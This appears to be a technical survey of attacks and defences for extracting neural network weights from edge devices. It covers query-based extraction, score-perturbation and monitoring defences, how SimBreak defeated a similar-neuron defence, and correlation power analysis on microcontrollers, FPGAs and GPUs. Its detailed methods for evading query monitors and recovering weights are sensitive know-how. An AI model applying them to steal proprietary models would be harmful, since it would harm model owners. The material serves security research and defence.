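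Rounding at every step of the calculation is a bigger obstacle. *Beyond Scalar Probes* reports tests on networks with one hidden layer that ran entirely in 64-bit, 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. At 32 bits, the best method still recovered the weights and bias of a typical neuron in a trained network to within 0.001, after scaling. At 16 bits, only 1% to 2% of the attempted crossings were usable, and on trained networks even the best method typically missed the direction of a neuron's weights by about 48 degrees. Measuring over longer distances did not help, because rounding noise hid the bends of other neurons. At 32 bits, about half of the distances that the attack accepted as straight crossed one of these bends. Edge chips that calculate in 16 bits or fewer get this protection without extra measures, at least until someone finds a better way of measuring.

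Random rounding gives limited protection, because the attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. Suppose a device rounds 6.3 to 6 with 70% probability and to 7 with 30% probability. The average of 1,000 answers will usually lie within 0.03 of the true value. The attacker does need more queries, since halving the error takes four times as many. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) puts the cost of stealing a simple linear classifier at Amazon's query prices at $0.09 without a defence and $3.65 with randomised answers.

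### Returning only the class

Returning only the winning class does not make the weights secret, but it raises the bill to billions of queries even for small networks.

This protection also makes the network less useful to its users. A clinic might need confidence scores to decide which scans to send to a specialist. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *ModelGuard* that users also need scores to recognise inputs unlike anything in the training data. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) report in *How to Steer Your Adversary* that OpenAI returned only 2% of the available scores that year and its competitor AI21 only 0.03%. They object that such cuts also make it harder for outsiders to examine a model. A device could add "uncertain" to its list of answers, but this would give the attacker another boundary to trace.

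### Copies trained on the answers

A thief who only wants a network that does the same job needs enough answers to train a copy, but not precise slopes. If the device returns a score yᵢ for each class i, and the copy gives that class probability pᵢ, training reduces −Σ yᵢ log pᵢ, which is smallest when the probabilities match the scores.

Mazeika and colleagues trained such copies of a classifier that correctly labels 94.0% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. The copy reached 91.0% when queried with 183,763 related photographs, and 89.8% with photographs of other things. Copying is less successful on harder tasks. A classifier for 200 species of bird was right 81.4% of the time, and its copies were right at most 59.7% of the time.

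In 2020, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed changing the scores to misdirect the training of a copy. Each training step moves the copy's weights along a sum of directions, one per class, and the returned scores determine how much each direction counts. Their method picks the scores that turn this sum as far as possible from the direction that the unaltered scores would give. The defender doesn't have the thief's network, so the method calculates the directions on a substitute network. It also needs a separate calculation for every class, which is very slow with thousands of classes.

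Mazeika and colleagues found a faster method. They choose a target direction, calculate how far each class's score pushes the copy along it, and shift probability from the least useful class to the most useful one. Suppose the true scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the classes push by −1, 0 and 2, and the defender allows a total change of 0.2. The method takes 0.1 from the first class and gives it to the third, returning 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first class still has the highest score, but the push along the target direction has grown by 0.3. Mazeika and colleagues proved that no other change of this size increases the push more. The calculation takes about as much computing as three more passes through the stand-in, in addition to the one that produces its output. If the stand-in is as large as the protected network, each answer takes roughly five times as much computing.

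When the defender accepted one extra percentage point of error, the error of a CIFAR-10 copy rose from 9% to 16.4%, compared with 12.6% under Orekondy's method. Small changes to the scores had very little effect, and an average total change of 0.1 per answer left the copy's error at 9.5%.

Attackers can try to undo the changes before training on the answers. The simplest way is to query several slightly altered versions of an image and average the answers, which *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes as a standard adaptive attack. This produces scores even when the device returns only classes. If seven of ten versions are classified as "wolf" and three as "dog", the attacker trains on scores of 0.7 and 0.3.

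Tang and colleagues compared defences under a range of such attacks. The table gives the accuracy of the copies, each trained on 50,000 queried photographs. The original networks were 85.7% accurate on Caltech256 (256 kinds of object), 82.2% on CUB200 (birds) and 75.1% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs).

| Answers and attack | Caltech256 | CUB200 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered scores | 83.0% | 71.3% | 66.0% |
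| Orekondy's method, attacker trains on the answers as they come | 66.2% | 49.9% | 59.4% |
| Orekondy's method, attacker trains a network to undo it | 80.2% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Orekondy's method, strongest attack | 82.8% | 71.2% | 65.3% |
| Scores rounded to one decimal, strongest attack | 81.8% | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| Winning class only, strongest attack | 75.8% | 53.3% | 61.2% |
| ModelGuard-S, strongest attack | 75.2% | 55.6% | 59.7% |

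The strongest attack on Orekondy's method removes nearly all of its protection. The attacker applies the defence to many possible true answers, keeps those that produce the answer the device gave, and averages them. The experiment made this too easy because it drew the candidates from near the true answer, which a real attacker doesn't know. The attack that trains a network to undo the changes did not have this advantage, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy on Caltech256 and about half on the bird dataset.

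Rounding answers to one decimal barely hinders copying, although its step of 0.1 is close to the 4-bit step at which both attacks on the weights failed. So a defence that works well against one kind of theft can be nearly useless against another.

ModelGuard-S is Tang and colleagues' own defence. It keeps a list of earlier answers for each winning class. When a new answer comes up, the device returns the first answer on the list that is close enough to it. If there is none, it adds the new answer to the list and returns it unchanged. Many different answers thus turn into the same one, and the attacker can't tell which of them was the true one. Tang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the squared error of any reconstruction of the scores:

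expected error ≥ (NC / 2πe) · exp(2h / NC).

Here N is the number of answers, C is the number of classes, and h is the entropy of the true scores given the returned ones, which measures how uncertain the true scores remain. The bound holds for every reconstruction method, but it does not limit how accurate a copy can be.

ModelGuard-S protects about as well as returning the class alone, while still giving users rough scores. Its slightly lower figures for Caltech256 and CIFAR-100 are no real advantage, because the defence never changes the winning class. An attacker can therefore discard the scores, average the classes over altered images and get the accuracy in the row above. The same is true of any defence that preserves the winning class. Such defences also don't hinder hard-label extraction of the weights, since they don't move the boundaries between the classes.

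Some defences change the winning class, but only for suspicious queries. Zhao and colleagues describe adaptive misinformation, which returns wrong predictions for inputs unlike the training data. In Tang and colleagues' tests on Caltech256, it lowered accuracy for honest users by 1.5 percentage points, and the best copied model still reached 82.8% accuracy. Returning wrong predictions for unusual inputs is also risky in a vehicle or medical device, where such an input may be a real emergency.

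### Watching and counting queries

A provider can try to detect users who are stealing the model, instead of altering its answers. Recent evaluations of this approach mostly concern language models in the cloud. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors. Two recognised an attack that generates its questions from templates and follow-ups, but questions from a fixed collection of ordinary prompts mostly passed as normal use. The paper also tested three methods that rewrite a model's answers to make them less useful as training data, and their effect also depended on the attack. One hampered the template attack but had little effect on two other attacks.

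Thieves can also spread their queries over many accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated extraction campaigns by 50 colluding accounts among real chatbot users. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught at most 1% of the campaigns. Monitors that looked for groups of accounts acting together caught 86% to 100% of the campaigns that used a ready-made set of mathematics questions, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. When half of each account's queries were ordinary chat, only one of the three main detectors still detected the campaigns, in 50% to 96% of weeks.

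These results overstate how well the monitors work, because thieves made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. When thieves made up 2.5% of accounts or less, no detector both caught them reliably and kept false alarms low. Honest customers who ran a standard mathematics test on a model set off one detector in about 80% of weeks. However, the campaigns that escaped every detector taught a small copy at most 42% as much as an undisguised campaign did.

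If a group of honest users behaves exactly like the thieves in a share π of all weeks, any monitor of this kind with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the thieves at most α/π of the time. For α = 1% and π = 5%, that limit is 20%.

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) analyses when detection could guarantee security. A detector is complete if it leaves honest users alone, and sound if it stops everyone who is extracting the model. Together, these properties restrict a thief to queries that look honest, so the model is safe if nobody can learn it from such queries. This condition often fails for copies, since ordinary photographs were enough to make them in the experiments above. It is more plausible for exact weights, because the attacks that recover them depend on carefully placed inputs.

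Query limits also work much better against exact extraction than against copying. At one answer per second, the three million queries of the 2020 attack take 35 days, and the 5.3 billion of the smaller hard-label extractions take 168 years, but the 50,000 queries behind each copy in the table take 14 hours. In a subtler version of the same idea, *QUEEN* (2024) estimates how many sensitive queries a defender can answer honestly before a copy becomes too accurate. *Let Them Steal* (2026) cites another scheme, which makes users solve a computing puzzle for each answer, so each query takes more computation but the output is unchanged.

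### When the attacker owns the device

Rounding the scores or returning only the class suits a device that never goes online, because both methods need almost no computing and no record of earlier queries. The chip must round or remove the scores internally, though, because an owner with a probe can read full scores on their way to another chip.

Defenses that alter scores are harder to run on a device. Mazeika and colleagues trained their stand-in network on the thief's own queries, which a manufacturer can't know in advance, and a small processor may not have room for a second network. ModelGuard-S has a more basic weakness, because its list starts empty and the first answer for each class goes out unchanged. If the list disappears when the power goes off, an owner can restart the device before every query and collect only true scores. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to fill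 the list at the factory or store it where the owner can't erase it.

An offline device lacks most of what detection relies on: accounts to compare, other customers to define normal use, and someone to review an alarm. A fixed camera also sends the model nearly identical frames all night, which resemble the queries of an attacker who changes the input in tiny steps. A device that shuts down when queries look suspicious may stop working for an honest owner.

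A limit on the query rate can work if the chip enforces it with a clock the owner can't manipulate, but the limit can't be lower than the rate the product needs. A camera that has to analyse 30 frames per second would answer the three million queries of the 2020 attack in 28 hours. A lifetime quota needs a counter that survives a restart and that the owner can't set back, and a thief can buy several devices to get several quotas. The quota would also have to cover normal use, which for the camera is about 9.5 billion answers in ten years, more than the 5.3 billion that hard-label extraction needed for each network with four hidden layers.

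## Changing the network so that neurons cannot be told apart

A manufacturer can also change the network before the product ships, instead of altering its answers. Query attacks read a neuron's signature from the jump in slope where the neuron switches, so the attacker has to know that the jump comes from a single neuron. One published defence trains the neurons of a layer to resemble each other, and an older one adds decoy neurons.

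### Training neurons to be alike

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, presented the training method at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Kurian and Aysu add a penalty for differences between neurons:

loss = task loss + λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The sum runs over pairs of neurons in the same layer, wᵢ stands for the weights of neuron i, and λ sets how much similarity matters relative to accuracy. Two neurons with weights (2, 1) and (1, −1) add 5λ to the loss. If training moves them to (1.6, 0.2) and (1.4, −0.2), they add 0.2λ. If the network loses too much accuracy, the designer can lower λ, apply the penalty only to the first layer, or apply it to some of the pairs, for example 14 of the 28 pairs in a layer of eight neurons.

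The penalty applies only during training. The finished network has the same layers and the same number of weights and MACs as an unprotected one, so the defence adds no latency, area or energy. Its drawbacks are the training run and any loss of accuracy.

Kurian and Aysu tested 13 MLPs with 784 inputs, one output and two to eight hidden layers of 8 to 128 neurons. They ran the extraction attack in the set-up that Foerster and colleagues used in 2024. The attack extracted the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours, with 655,000 to 12 million queries. It extracted none of the retrained networks within 48 hours, and Kurian and Aysu counted these as secure. On the seven networks trained on MNIST, accuracy changed by −0.92 to +0.83 percentage points.

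These networks are an easy test of whether the change reduces accuracy. The unprotected ones classified only 70% to 91% of the digits correctly, whereas a small convolutional network reaches almost 99%. The largest networks, with about 100,000 weights in the first layer, were trained on random data, so they have no meaningful accuracy to lose. Each original also has only one retrained version, so gains and losses of this size may be ordinary variation between training runs.

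### What identical neurons hide

Kurian and Aysu argue that if two neurons switch together, the jump mixes their contributions and the attacker can't isolate either one. The extreme case is a pair of identical neurons:

3 · ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + 2 · ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) = 5 · ReLU(2x₁ + x₂).

The jump is 3 · (2, 1) + 2 · (2, 1) = (10, 5). Its 2-to-1 ratio is the correct signature of both neurons, and a copy that merges them into one neuron computes exactly the same function.

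The paper's own derivation leads to this result, although Kurian and Aysu read it the other way. They give the neurons incoming weights (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) and outgoing weights c₁ and c₂, and find that the attacker measures the ratio

(c₁a₂ + c₂b₂) / (c₁a₁ + c₂b₁).

They call this signature incorrect because it mixes both neurons. But they assume the neurons are identical, so c₁ + c₂ cancels and leaves a₂/a₁, the right answer. The cancellation fails only if c₁ = −c₂. Then there is no bend to find, but the pair also contributes nothing to the output, so the copy can leave it out.

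Merging also works in deeper networks. Each neuron in the next layer receives the same value twice, so the copy can add the two weights that neuron applies to it. The thief does not learn the original number of neurons or how the 5 divides into 3 and 2, but needs neither to run the copy. Wu and colleagues, who published an attack on the defence in November 2026, make a similar point in a footnote, where they say the attacker can reuse one recovered signature for all neurons with the same weights and bias.

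The existing attack program gets stuck on identical neurons. It sorts critical points into groups, one per neuron, and keeps collecting more until it has as many groups as the layer has neurons. Kurian and Aysu report that on protected networks the program finds too few groups and keeps searching. This is a fault in the stopping rule, and an attacker can avoid it by accepting a smaller number of neurons.

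A layer of identical neurons would also be nearly useless, since they would all output the same number. The protected networks kept their accuracy, so their neurons must still differ in ways that matter to the task.

### When neurons are only similar

Suppose the second neuron differs slightly from the first:

f = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + 2 · ReLU(2x₁ + 1.01x₂).

With x₂ held at −2, the output bends at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 1.01. An attacker using a step of 0.001 measures jumps of 6 and 3 along the two axes at the first bend, which is the first neuron's signature, and jumps of 4 and 2.02 at the second bend, which is the second neuron's. A step of 0.1 crosses both bends and gives jumps of 9.6 and 4.62, whose ratio matches neither neuron's. The defence therefore works only if the gap between the bends is smaller than the shortest step the attacker can use.

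When the gap is that small, the attacker can again merge the two neurons. If the attacker treats both as the first one, the copy computes 5 · ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and is off by at most 0.02 · |x₂|. In general, replacing a neuron's weights w′ and bias b′ with w and b changes its contribution by at most |c| · |(w′ − w)·x + b′ − b|, where c is the outgoing weight, because the ReLU never enlarges a difference. So if two neurons are too similar to separate, merging them causes only a small error. That error still matters if the attacker wants to continue to deeper layers. Similar neurons would help a defender most on a chip with 16-bit arithmetic, where attackers can't use short steps, but neither paper tests that combination.

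Mixed jumps are easier to recognise when the network has several outputs. *Beyond Scalar Probes* shows that when one neuron switches, the jumps in all the outputs are multiples of the same vector. If the first output weights the two neurons above by 3 and 2, and a second weights them by 1 and 4, crossing both bends changes the slopes by (10, 5.02) in one output and (10, 5.04) in the other. These are not multiples of each other, so the attacker knows that the step was too long. The attacker can't make this check on the networks in Kurian and Aysu's tests, which have only one output.

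The penalty is also a poor measure of what an attacker sees. Rescaling a neuron changes neither the function nor the signature. If training divides the weights (2, 1) and (1, −1) by ten and compensates in the next layer, the penalty falls from 5λ to 0.05λ, but the neurons are exactly as easy to tell apart. Kurian and Aysu report that first-layer weights ranged from −2.5 to 2.5 in an ordinary network and from −0.2 to 0.2 in its protected version, and take this as a sign of similarity, but shrinking all the weights would also narrow the range.

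### How the defence broke

Wu and colleagues checked how often neurons in protected networks switch together. They ran the attack's search for critical points on six of the networks that Kurian and Aysu had released, which had two to eight hidden layers of 8 to 64 neurons. Around each point they tried 1,571 directions and used the true weights to count the steps that switched more than one first-layer neuron. With steps of about 0.00003 or less, none of the 1.6 million did. At 0.0001 there were 15, all in one network. Even at 0.001, the share was at most 3.4% in any network, so the attacker could still measure the neurons one at a time.

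The attack failed later, when it sorted its measurements by neuron. Each measurement has an unknown scale, so the original program divides the entries of each measurement by one of those entries, then counts how many of the results agree between two measurements. With 784 inputs, ten agreeing entries are enough for a match, even if the other 774 differ. The program also groups measurements that are connected by a chain of matches, so one false match can merge the groups of two neurons. Wu and colleagues found no false matches in four ordinary networks, but between 83 and 50,074 in the protected networks of the same sizes. In each protected network, the false matches merged all the first-layer neurons into a single group.

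Their replacement, SimBreak, compares all the entries that two measurements share. It finds the scale that brings the measurements closest together and checks how much difference is left. For example, a rule that requires only three entries to agree would match (2, 4, 6, 8) with (1, 2, 3, 9), because the first three entries of one are twice those of the other. SimBreak rejects this match because the best scale, about 1.05, leaves a difference equal to 35% of the first measurement's length. It would match (2, 4, 6, 8) with (1, 2, 3, 4), which fits exactly at a scale of 2. SimBreak then applies the same scale to the biases, which separates neurons that have parallel weights but switch at different places.

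With this one change, the attack recovered every first-layer signature in all six networks, whereas the original rule had recovered none. The relative error was at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. The attack needed about 27 critical points for the smallest network and about 200 for the widest.

Wu and colleagues did not go on to recover the signs or the later layers, so nobody has yet shown a complete extraction of a protected network. Similar neurons may still make those steps harder. One way to find signs is to write a slope as a mixture of signatures, which becomes very sensitive to error when the signatures are similar. With the signatures (2, 1) and (2, 1.01), the slope (10, 5.02) gives the coefficients 3 and 2, but the slope (10, 5.03) gives 2 and 3, so an error of 0.2% in one entry changes both coefficients by 1. Signatures as accurate as those in the experiment can easily tolerate this sensitivity,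 at least in 64-bit arithmetic.

Kurian and Aysu also hoped that making neurons similar would leave more signs uncertain than an attacker could search through. For Foerster and colleagues, the limit was about ten neurons. Liu and colleagues have since made that search unnecessary, but they tested their method only on ordinary networks.

### What a success probability of 0.0017 means

Kurian and Aysu also give a formula for an attack's chance of success. It estimates the probability that a random input activates only one of the two least similar neurons in a layer. For a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, they report that the estimate fell from 0.74 to 0.0017. NC State's press release, *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, presents the formula as a way to judge a network's robustness without running attacks for days.

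An attack makes millions of queries, so a small probability per input offers little protection. After n random inputs, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0017)ⁿ,

which passes 50% at about 400 inputs and 99% at about 2,700. Extracting the unprotected version of this network took 5.65 million queries. The same number of random inputs would include about 9,600 successes. Attackers do better than random anyway, because a binary search leads them straight to each bend.

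Even if the attack did take 435 times as long, it would need about two months instead of 3.5 hours. A test that stops after 48 hours can't show whether the network is impossible to extract or would only take that much longer.

The figure of 0.0017 is also hard to reconcile with the network's accuracy, which fell by less than one point from 88.7%. If even the least similar pair disagreed on only 0.17% of inputs, all 16 neurons would almost always switch together, and the layer would pass on little more than a single number. The discrepancy may be partly explained by the formula's omission of the biases, which makes it treat neurons with parallel weights as identical even if they switch at different places.

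Kurian and Aysu claim no mathematical guarantee. They write that the attack remains polynomial in time and queries, and that the defence "does not improve the theoretical security" but makes the search for critical points take longer in practice. In the press release, Aysu expected attackers to find a way around the defence eventually. SimBreak appeared within a year of the conference.

### Adding decoy neurons

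Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga had proposed a different change in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They insert a small convolutional network, which they call a parasitic layer, between two layers of the original and train it to return its input almost unchanged. Its ReLUs add bends that an attacker has to separate from those of the original network.

A network that only copies its input may contain no useful decoys. For example, ReLU(x + 5) − 5 equals x for every x above −5, so if the values stay above −5, the neuron never switches and adds no extra bend. Chabanne and colleagues therefore train the inserted network to return its input plus a fixed pattern of random noise, and keep its biases very small or remove them. Without large biases, the network can't keep all its ReLUs active or add the noise as a constant, so its neurons have to switch within the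 range of real inputs.

They tested the idea on LeNet, a small convolutional network for reading digits. Each inserted network has four layers of 5-by-5 filters, and in most tests it processed 256 of the values in one layer. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original in most of these tests, but fell by about 2.5 points in the worst one. In another experiment, the inserted network processed all the values of the first layer of a LeNet that was originally 99.11% accurate.

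| Strength of the noise | Accuracy without biases | Adversarial examples disabled | Accuracy with small biases | Adversarial examples disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.18% | 16.5% | 98.79% | 46.5% |
| 0.2 | 98.28% | 42% | 98.00% | 48% |
| 0.3 | 93.33% | 52% | 98.27% | 45% |

The adversarial examples are digits altered slightly so that the original network misclassified them. The table gives the share that no longer fooled the protected network. Chabanne and colleagues use this share as a sign that the bends have moved, since the bends shape the boundaries between classes. But the share doesn't measure how hard extraction is, and any small change to the weights could disable some of these examples. The paper reports no extraction attempt and leaves that to future work.

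It gives no running times either, and says only that the overhead is small and equals the extra computation. The four layers apply about 300 weights at each of 256 positions, so one inserted network adds about 77,000 MACs per image. That is three times the total for the 32-neuron image network from the first section, but only about a fifth of the roughly 400,000 MACs in a classic LeNet. The layers also have to run one after another, which adds latency on a chip that could otherwise do many operations at once.

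Chabanne and colleagues proposed a defence against this kind of extraction in May 2020, two months after the attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, which they named as a target. Kurian and Aysu nevertheless call their own method the first such defence, and Wu and colleagues repeat the claim. Kurian and Aysu don't cite Chabanne and colleagues, although they do mention a 2020 scheme that adds deceptive neurons. They can fairly claim to have gone further in testing, because they ran a real extraction attack against their defence, although they didn't modify the attack.

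No one seems to have tested parasitic layers against any extraction attack, including those from 2026. Extra layers are also a smaller obstacle than they were in 2020, because attackers no longer have to try every combination of signs.

Keeping the extra layers secret may not help either. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* identifies convolutional layers from the recovered weights. A neuron with a 5-by-5 filter has non-zero weights only for a small square of its inputs, so the positions of the zeros reveal the size of the filter and how far it moves at each step. In tests, the attack recovered every network's architecture exactly, with few additional queries. However, it assumes ordinary convolutional layers, so it would have to be adapted for a parasitic network that processes only some of a layer's values.

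The thief doesn't have to remove the decoys, since a copy that includes them works as well as the product. Neither decoys nor similar neurons do much to stop a thief who trains a copy on the network's answers, because both defences are designed to leave those answers almost unchanged.

Chabanne and colleagues suggest that a server could insert different parasitic networks for each query. The attacker looks for small changes in slope by comparing answers to nearly identical inputs, and differences between the inserted networks would swamp those changes. An attacker who averaged repeated queries would recover some of the signal. A device could also vary its parasitic networks if it stored several and had a source of randomness that its owner couldn't control. A follow-up paper, *Parasite*, applies changing parasitic networks to the input to defend against attackers who measure electromagnetic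 emissions, but tests the idea only in simulation.

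## How power use and electromagnetic emissions reveal weights

An attacker who owns the chip can measure it directly and doesn't need its answers. Even if the chip rounds its scores or returns only hard labels, or the network has similar neurons, the chip still multiplies inputs by secret weights, and each multiplication affects the current it draws. To recover a weight from this current, the attacker needs known inputs, many traces, and a prediction of how each possible weight would change the current.

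### Why changing bits draw power

A chip represents each bit by the voltage on a wire, high for 1 and low for 0. Switching from 0 to 1 draws a small charge from the power supply into the wire and the transistors connected to it, and switching back lets the charge drain away. A wire that keeps its value needs almost no current, so the chip's power use rises and falls with the number of bits that change. Currents also create magnetic fields, so a small coil near the chip picks up the same activity, most strongly from the nearest circuits.

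Attackers use a leakage model, a simple rule that predicts which values will draw more power than others, rather than calculating the exact current. One such model predicts power use from the Hamming distance between two values, which is the number of bit positions in which they differ. When 8 (1000 in binary) replaces 7 (0111) in a register, a small store inside a processor, all four bits change, so the distance is 4. This model suits registers because the old value stays there until a new one overwrites it.

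The Hamming weight of a value is the number of ones in its binary form, so 7 has a weight of 3 and 8 has a weight of 1. It equals the Hamming distance from zero, so it is a suitable model for wires that return to zero before each new value. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) used this model because their microcontrollers set the whole data bus to zero before every instruction.

### Guessing one weight

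In correlation power analysis (CPA), the attacker tries every possible value of a weight and keeps the one whose predicted power use best matches the measured traces. Suppose a microcontroller multiplies a known input by a secret weight of 3, 5 or 9 and stores the product. The attacker inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 and measures the power as the chip stores each product. The table compares these measurements, in arbitrary units, with the number of ones in the binary product for each candidate weight.

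| Input | Measured power | If the weight is 3 | If the weight is 5 | If the weight is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | 000011: 2 ones | 000101: 2 ones | 001001: 2 ones |
| 3 | 13.8 | 001001: 2 ones | 001111: 4 ones | 011011: 4 ones |
| 5 | 13.1 | 001111: 4 ones | 011001: 3 ones | 101101: 4 ones |
| 7 | 12.9 | 010101: 3 ones | 100011: 3 ones | 111111: 6 ones |
| Correlation | | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

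The last row is the correlation between the predictions h and the measurements t:

ρ = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² ),

where h̄ and t̄ are the averages. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The attacker doesn't need to know how much power the rest of the chip uses or how much each bit adds, because neither affects the correlation. The best match is 5.

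A real trace contains thousands or millions of readings, and the attacker may not know which one corresponds to the product. Attackers therefore usually calculate the correlation at every reading. With enough traces, the correlation for the correct weight peaks when the chip handles the product.

A weight of 10 would fit these measurements as well as 5 does, because doubling a binary number shifts its ones one place to the left without changing how many there are. The attacker can usually rule out such alternatives using the weights that follow.

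### Following the running sum

Each value of a neuron's running sum depends on the one before it. Suppose the attacker has found that the first weight is 5 and sends the inputs 3 and then 2. After the first MAC, the sum is 15 (001111). If the second weight is 1, the sum becomes 17 (010001) and four bits change. If it is 4, the sum becomes 23 (010111) and two bits change. The attacker can test candidates for the second weight this way, then use the result to test the third, and so on.

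Attackers need far fewer guesses if they test weights one at a time. A filter with nine 8-bit weights has 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, possible combinations, but testing the weights in sequence takes only 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses. The attacker can use the same traces for every weight, because each trace records the whole calculation. After recovering a layer, the attacker uses its outputs as the known inputs to the next, as in the query attacks.

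An early mistake spoils later predictions. An attacker who believed the first weight was 3 would expect a second weight of 1 to take the sum from 9 to 11, which changes one bit instead of four. A sudden drop in correlation can therefore reveal an earlier error. Later weights can also show whether the first weight is 5 or 10. If one of them is 100, the doubled alternative would need a weight of 200, which doesn't fit into a signed 8-bit number.

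The attacker also has to know the sum's starting value. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) suggests starting from the neuron's secret bias instead of zero. The attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which for two 16-bit numbers means 2³² combinations instead of 2¹⁶. This adds almost no work for the chip, but it makes only the first guess harder.

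### Microcontrollers

Batina and colleagues used correlation power analysis to copy whole networks from microcontrollers. They opened the packages of an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit Arm Cortex-M3 and held a probe over the silicon. Multiplications and activation functions have visibly different shapes in a trace, so the researchers could count the neurons by eye. To find the end of a layer, they attacked the next neuron twice, once assuming that it received the same inputs as the neurons already found and once assuming that it received their outputs. The wrong assumption gave a lower correlation.

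The networks on the 8-bit chip stored weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Batina and colleagues avoided testing billions of values by searching between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, or by recovering only the leading binary digits. In one test, they recovered a weight of 0.89 as 0.890625. An error of that size has little effect on a neural network, though it would make a cryptographic key useless. The attack took about 1,000 traces on the 8-bit chip and twice as many on the Arm chip.

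On the Arm chip, the researchers copied an MLP with four hidden layers of 200 neurons and about 280,000 weights in total. The recovered weights were off by 0.0025 on average, and the copy classified 98.15% of handwritten digits correctly, against 98.16% for the original. They also copied a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and the copy's accuracy was 78.11%, against 78.47% for the original. Identifying one of this network's 8-bit weights took about 10,000 traces if the chip shortened the product of the weight and its input to 8 bits before storing it, and about 50,000 if the chip stored the product in a longer format.

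### Why noise and parallel hardware require more traces

Even a wrong guess correlates slightly with the traces by chance. With N traces, this chance correlation is typically about 1/√N. For the right guess to reach four times that level, the attacker needs

N = 16 / ρ²

traces, where ρ is the correlation that the right guess would show over an unlimited number of traces. If noise cuts ρ to a tenth, the attacker needs a hundred times as many.

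The formula gives the minimum number of traces. For the convolutional network, Batina and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.34 and 0.1, for which the formula gives about 140 and 1,600 traces. They probably needed far more because neighbouring weights produce similar products. The attacker then has to tell apart two nearly equal correlations, which takes more traces than distinguishing one from chance.

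Parallel hardware lowers ρ. Suppose K units work at once, their power use varies equally and independently, and the attacker predicts only one of them. That unit accounts for 1/K of the total variance, so ρ is 1/√K and N is 16K. For a grid of 256 by 256 MAC units, N is about a million traces, ignoring noise from the measuring equipment. A small probe directly above one unit helps the attacker because it picks up less from the others.

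Irregular timing further increases the number of traces an attacker needs. If an operation falls at random into one of three clock cycles, a reading from any one cycle captures that operation in only a third of the traces. The correlation falls to about a third of its original value, and the attacker needs nine times as many traces. Attackers try to line up the traces before analysing them, or average neighbouring cycles so that the operation is always included.

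### An FPGA with one-bit weights

*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019) attacks a parallel circuit on an FPGA. The network recognises handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Each of its roughly 2.9 million weights is −1 or +1, so a neuron only adds or subtracts its inputs. The circuit combines the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on through ten stages. A register in the second stage holds a sum of four inputs, such as a − b + c + d, so the attacker has 16 combinations of weights to test.

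Every register receives a new sum in each clock cycle, so Dubey and colleagues predicted the Hamming distance between successive sums and added up the distances for all registers. After about 45,000 traces, the correct combination of signs stood out with 99.99% confidence. The combination with all four signs reversed also matched, because reversing them inverts nearly every bit of each sum, so successive sums still differ in almost the same places.

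*MaskedNet* is better known for a much lower figure, 200 traces, which comes from a different test. Dubey and colleagues ran that test on the masked version of the circuit with its random number generator switched off, which they treat as equivalent to having no protection. Both tests used a 24 MHz clock and a low-noise board, which made the attack easier. Dubey and colleagues recovered weights and biases at selected points in the circuit and argue that an attacker could repeat the method for every neuron, but they don't report extracting the whole network.

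### Graphics processors

Edge GPUs are harder targets because they run at much higher clock speeds and execute groups of 32 threads together on a schedule that varies from run to run. BarraCUDA, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first attack to recover weights from a GPU through physical measurements. It targeted two Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. The attackers removed the heatsinks and placed a probe between capacitors in the power supply.

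They first practised on an identical board with weights they could set themselves. Reading Nvidia's compiled code showed them the order in which the chip adds up the products. To find the moment when it uses a particular weight, they recorded one set of traces with that weight fixed and another with the weight chosen at random each time. They then calculated

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

at every reading, where m, s² and n are the average, the variance and the number of traces in each set. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 is strong evidence that the reading depends on the weight. This is test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), which designers also use to test defences. TVLA detects a dependence but does not show that anyone can extract the weight from it.

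The attackers used EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of weights, and filled it with random values instead of trained ones. On the Jetson Nano, which calculated in 16-bit floating point, they recovered 9,564 weights and biases from the first two layers. They tested about 35,000 candidate values for each and needed up to 20 million traces, which took ten days to record. Calculating each weight then took six minutes. At that rate, one graphics card would need more than 11 years for a million weights, although many cards could share the work.

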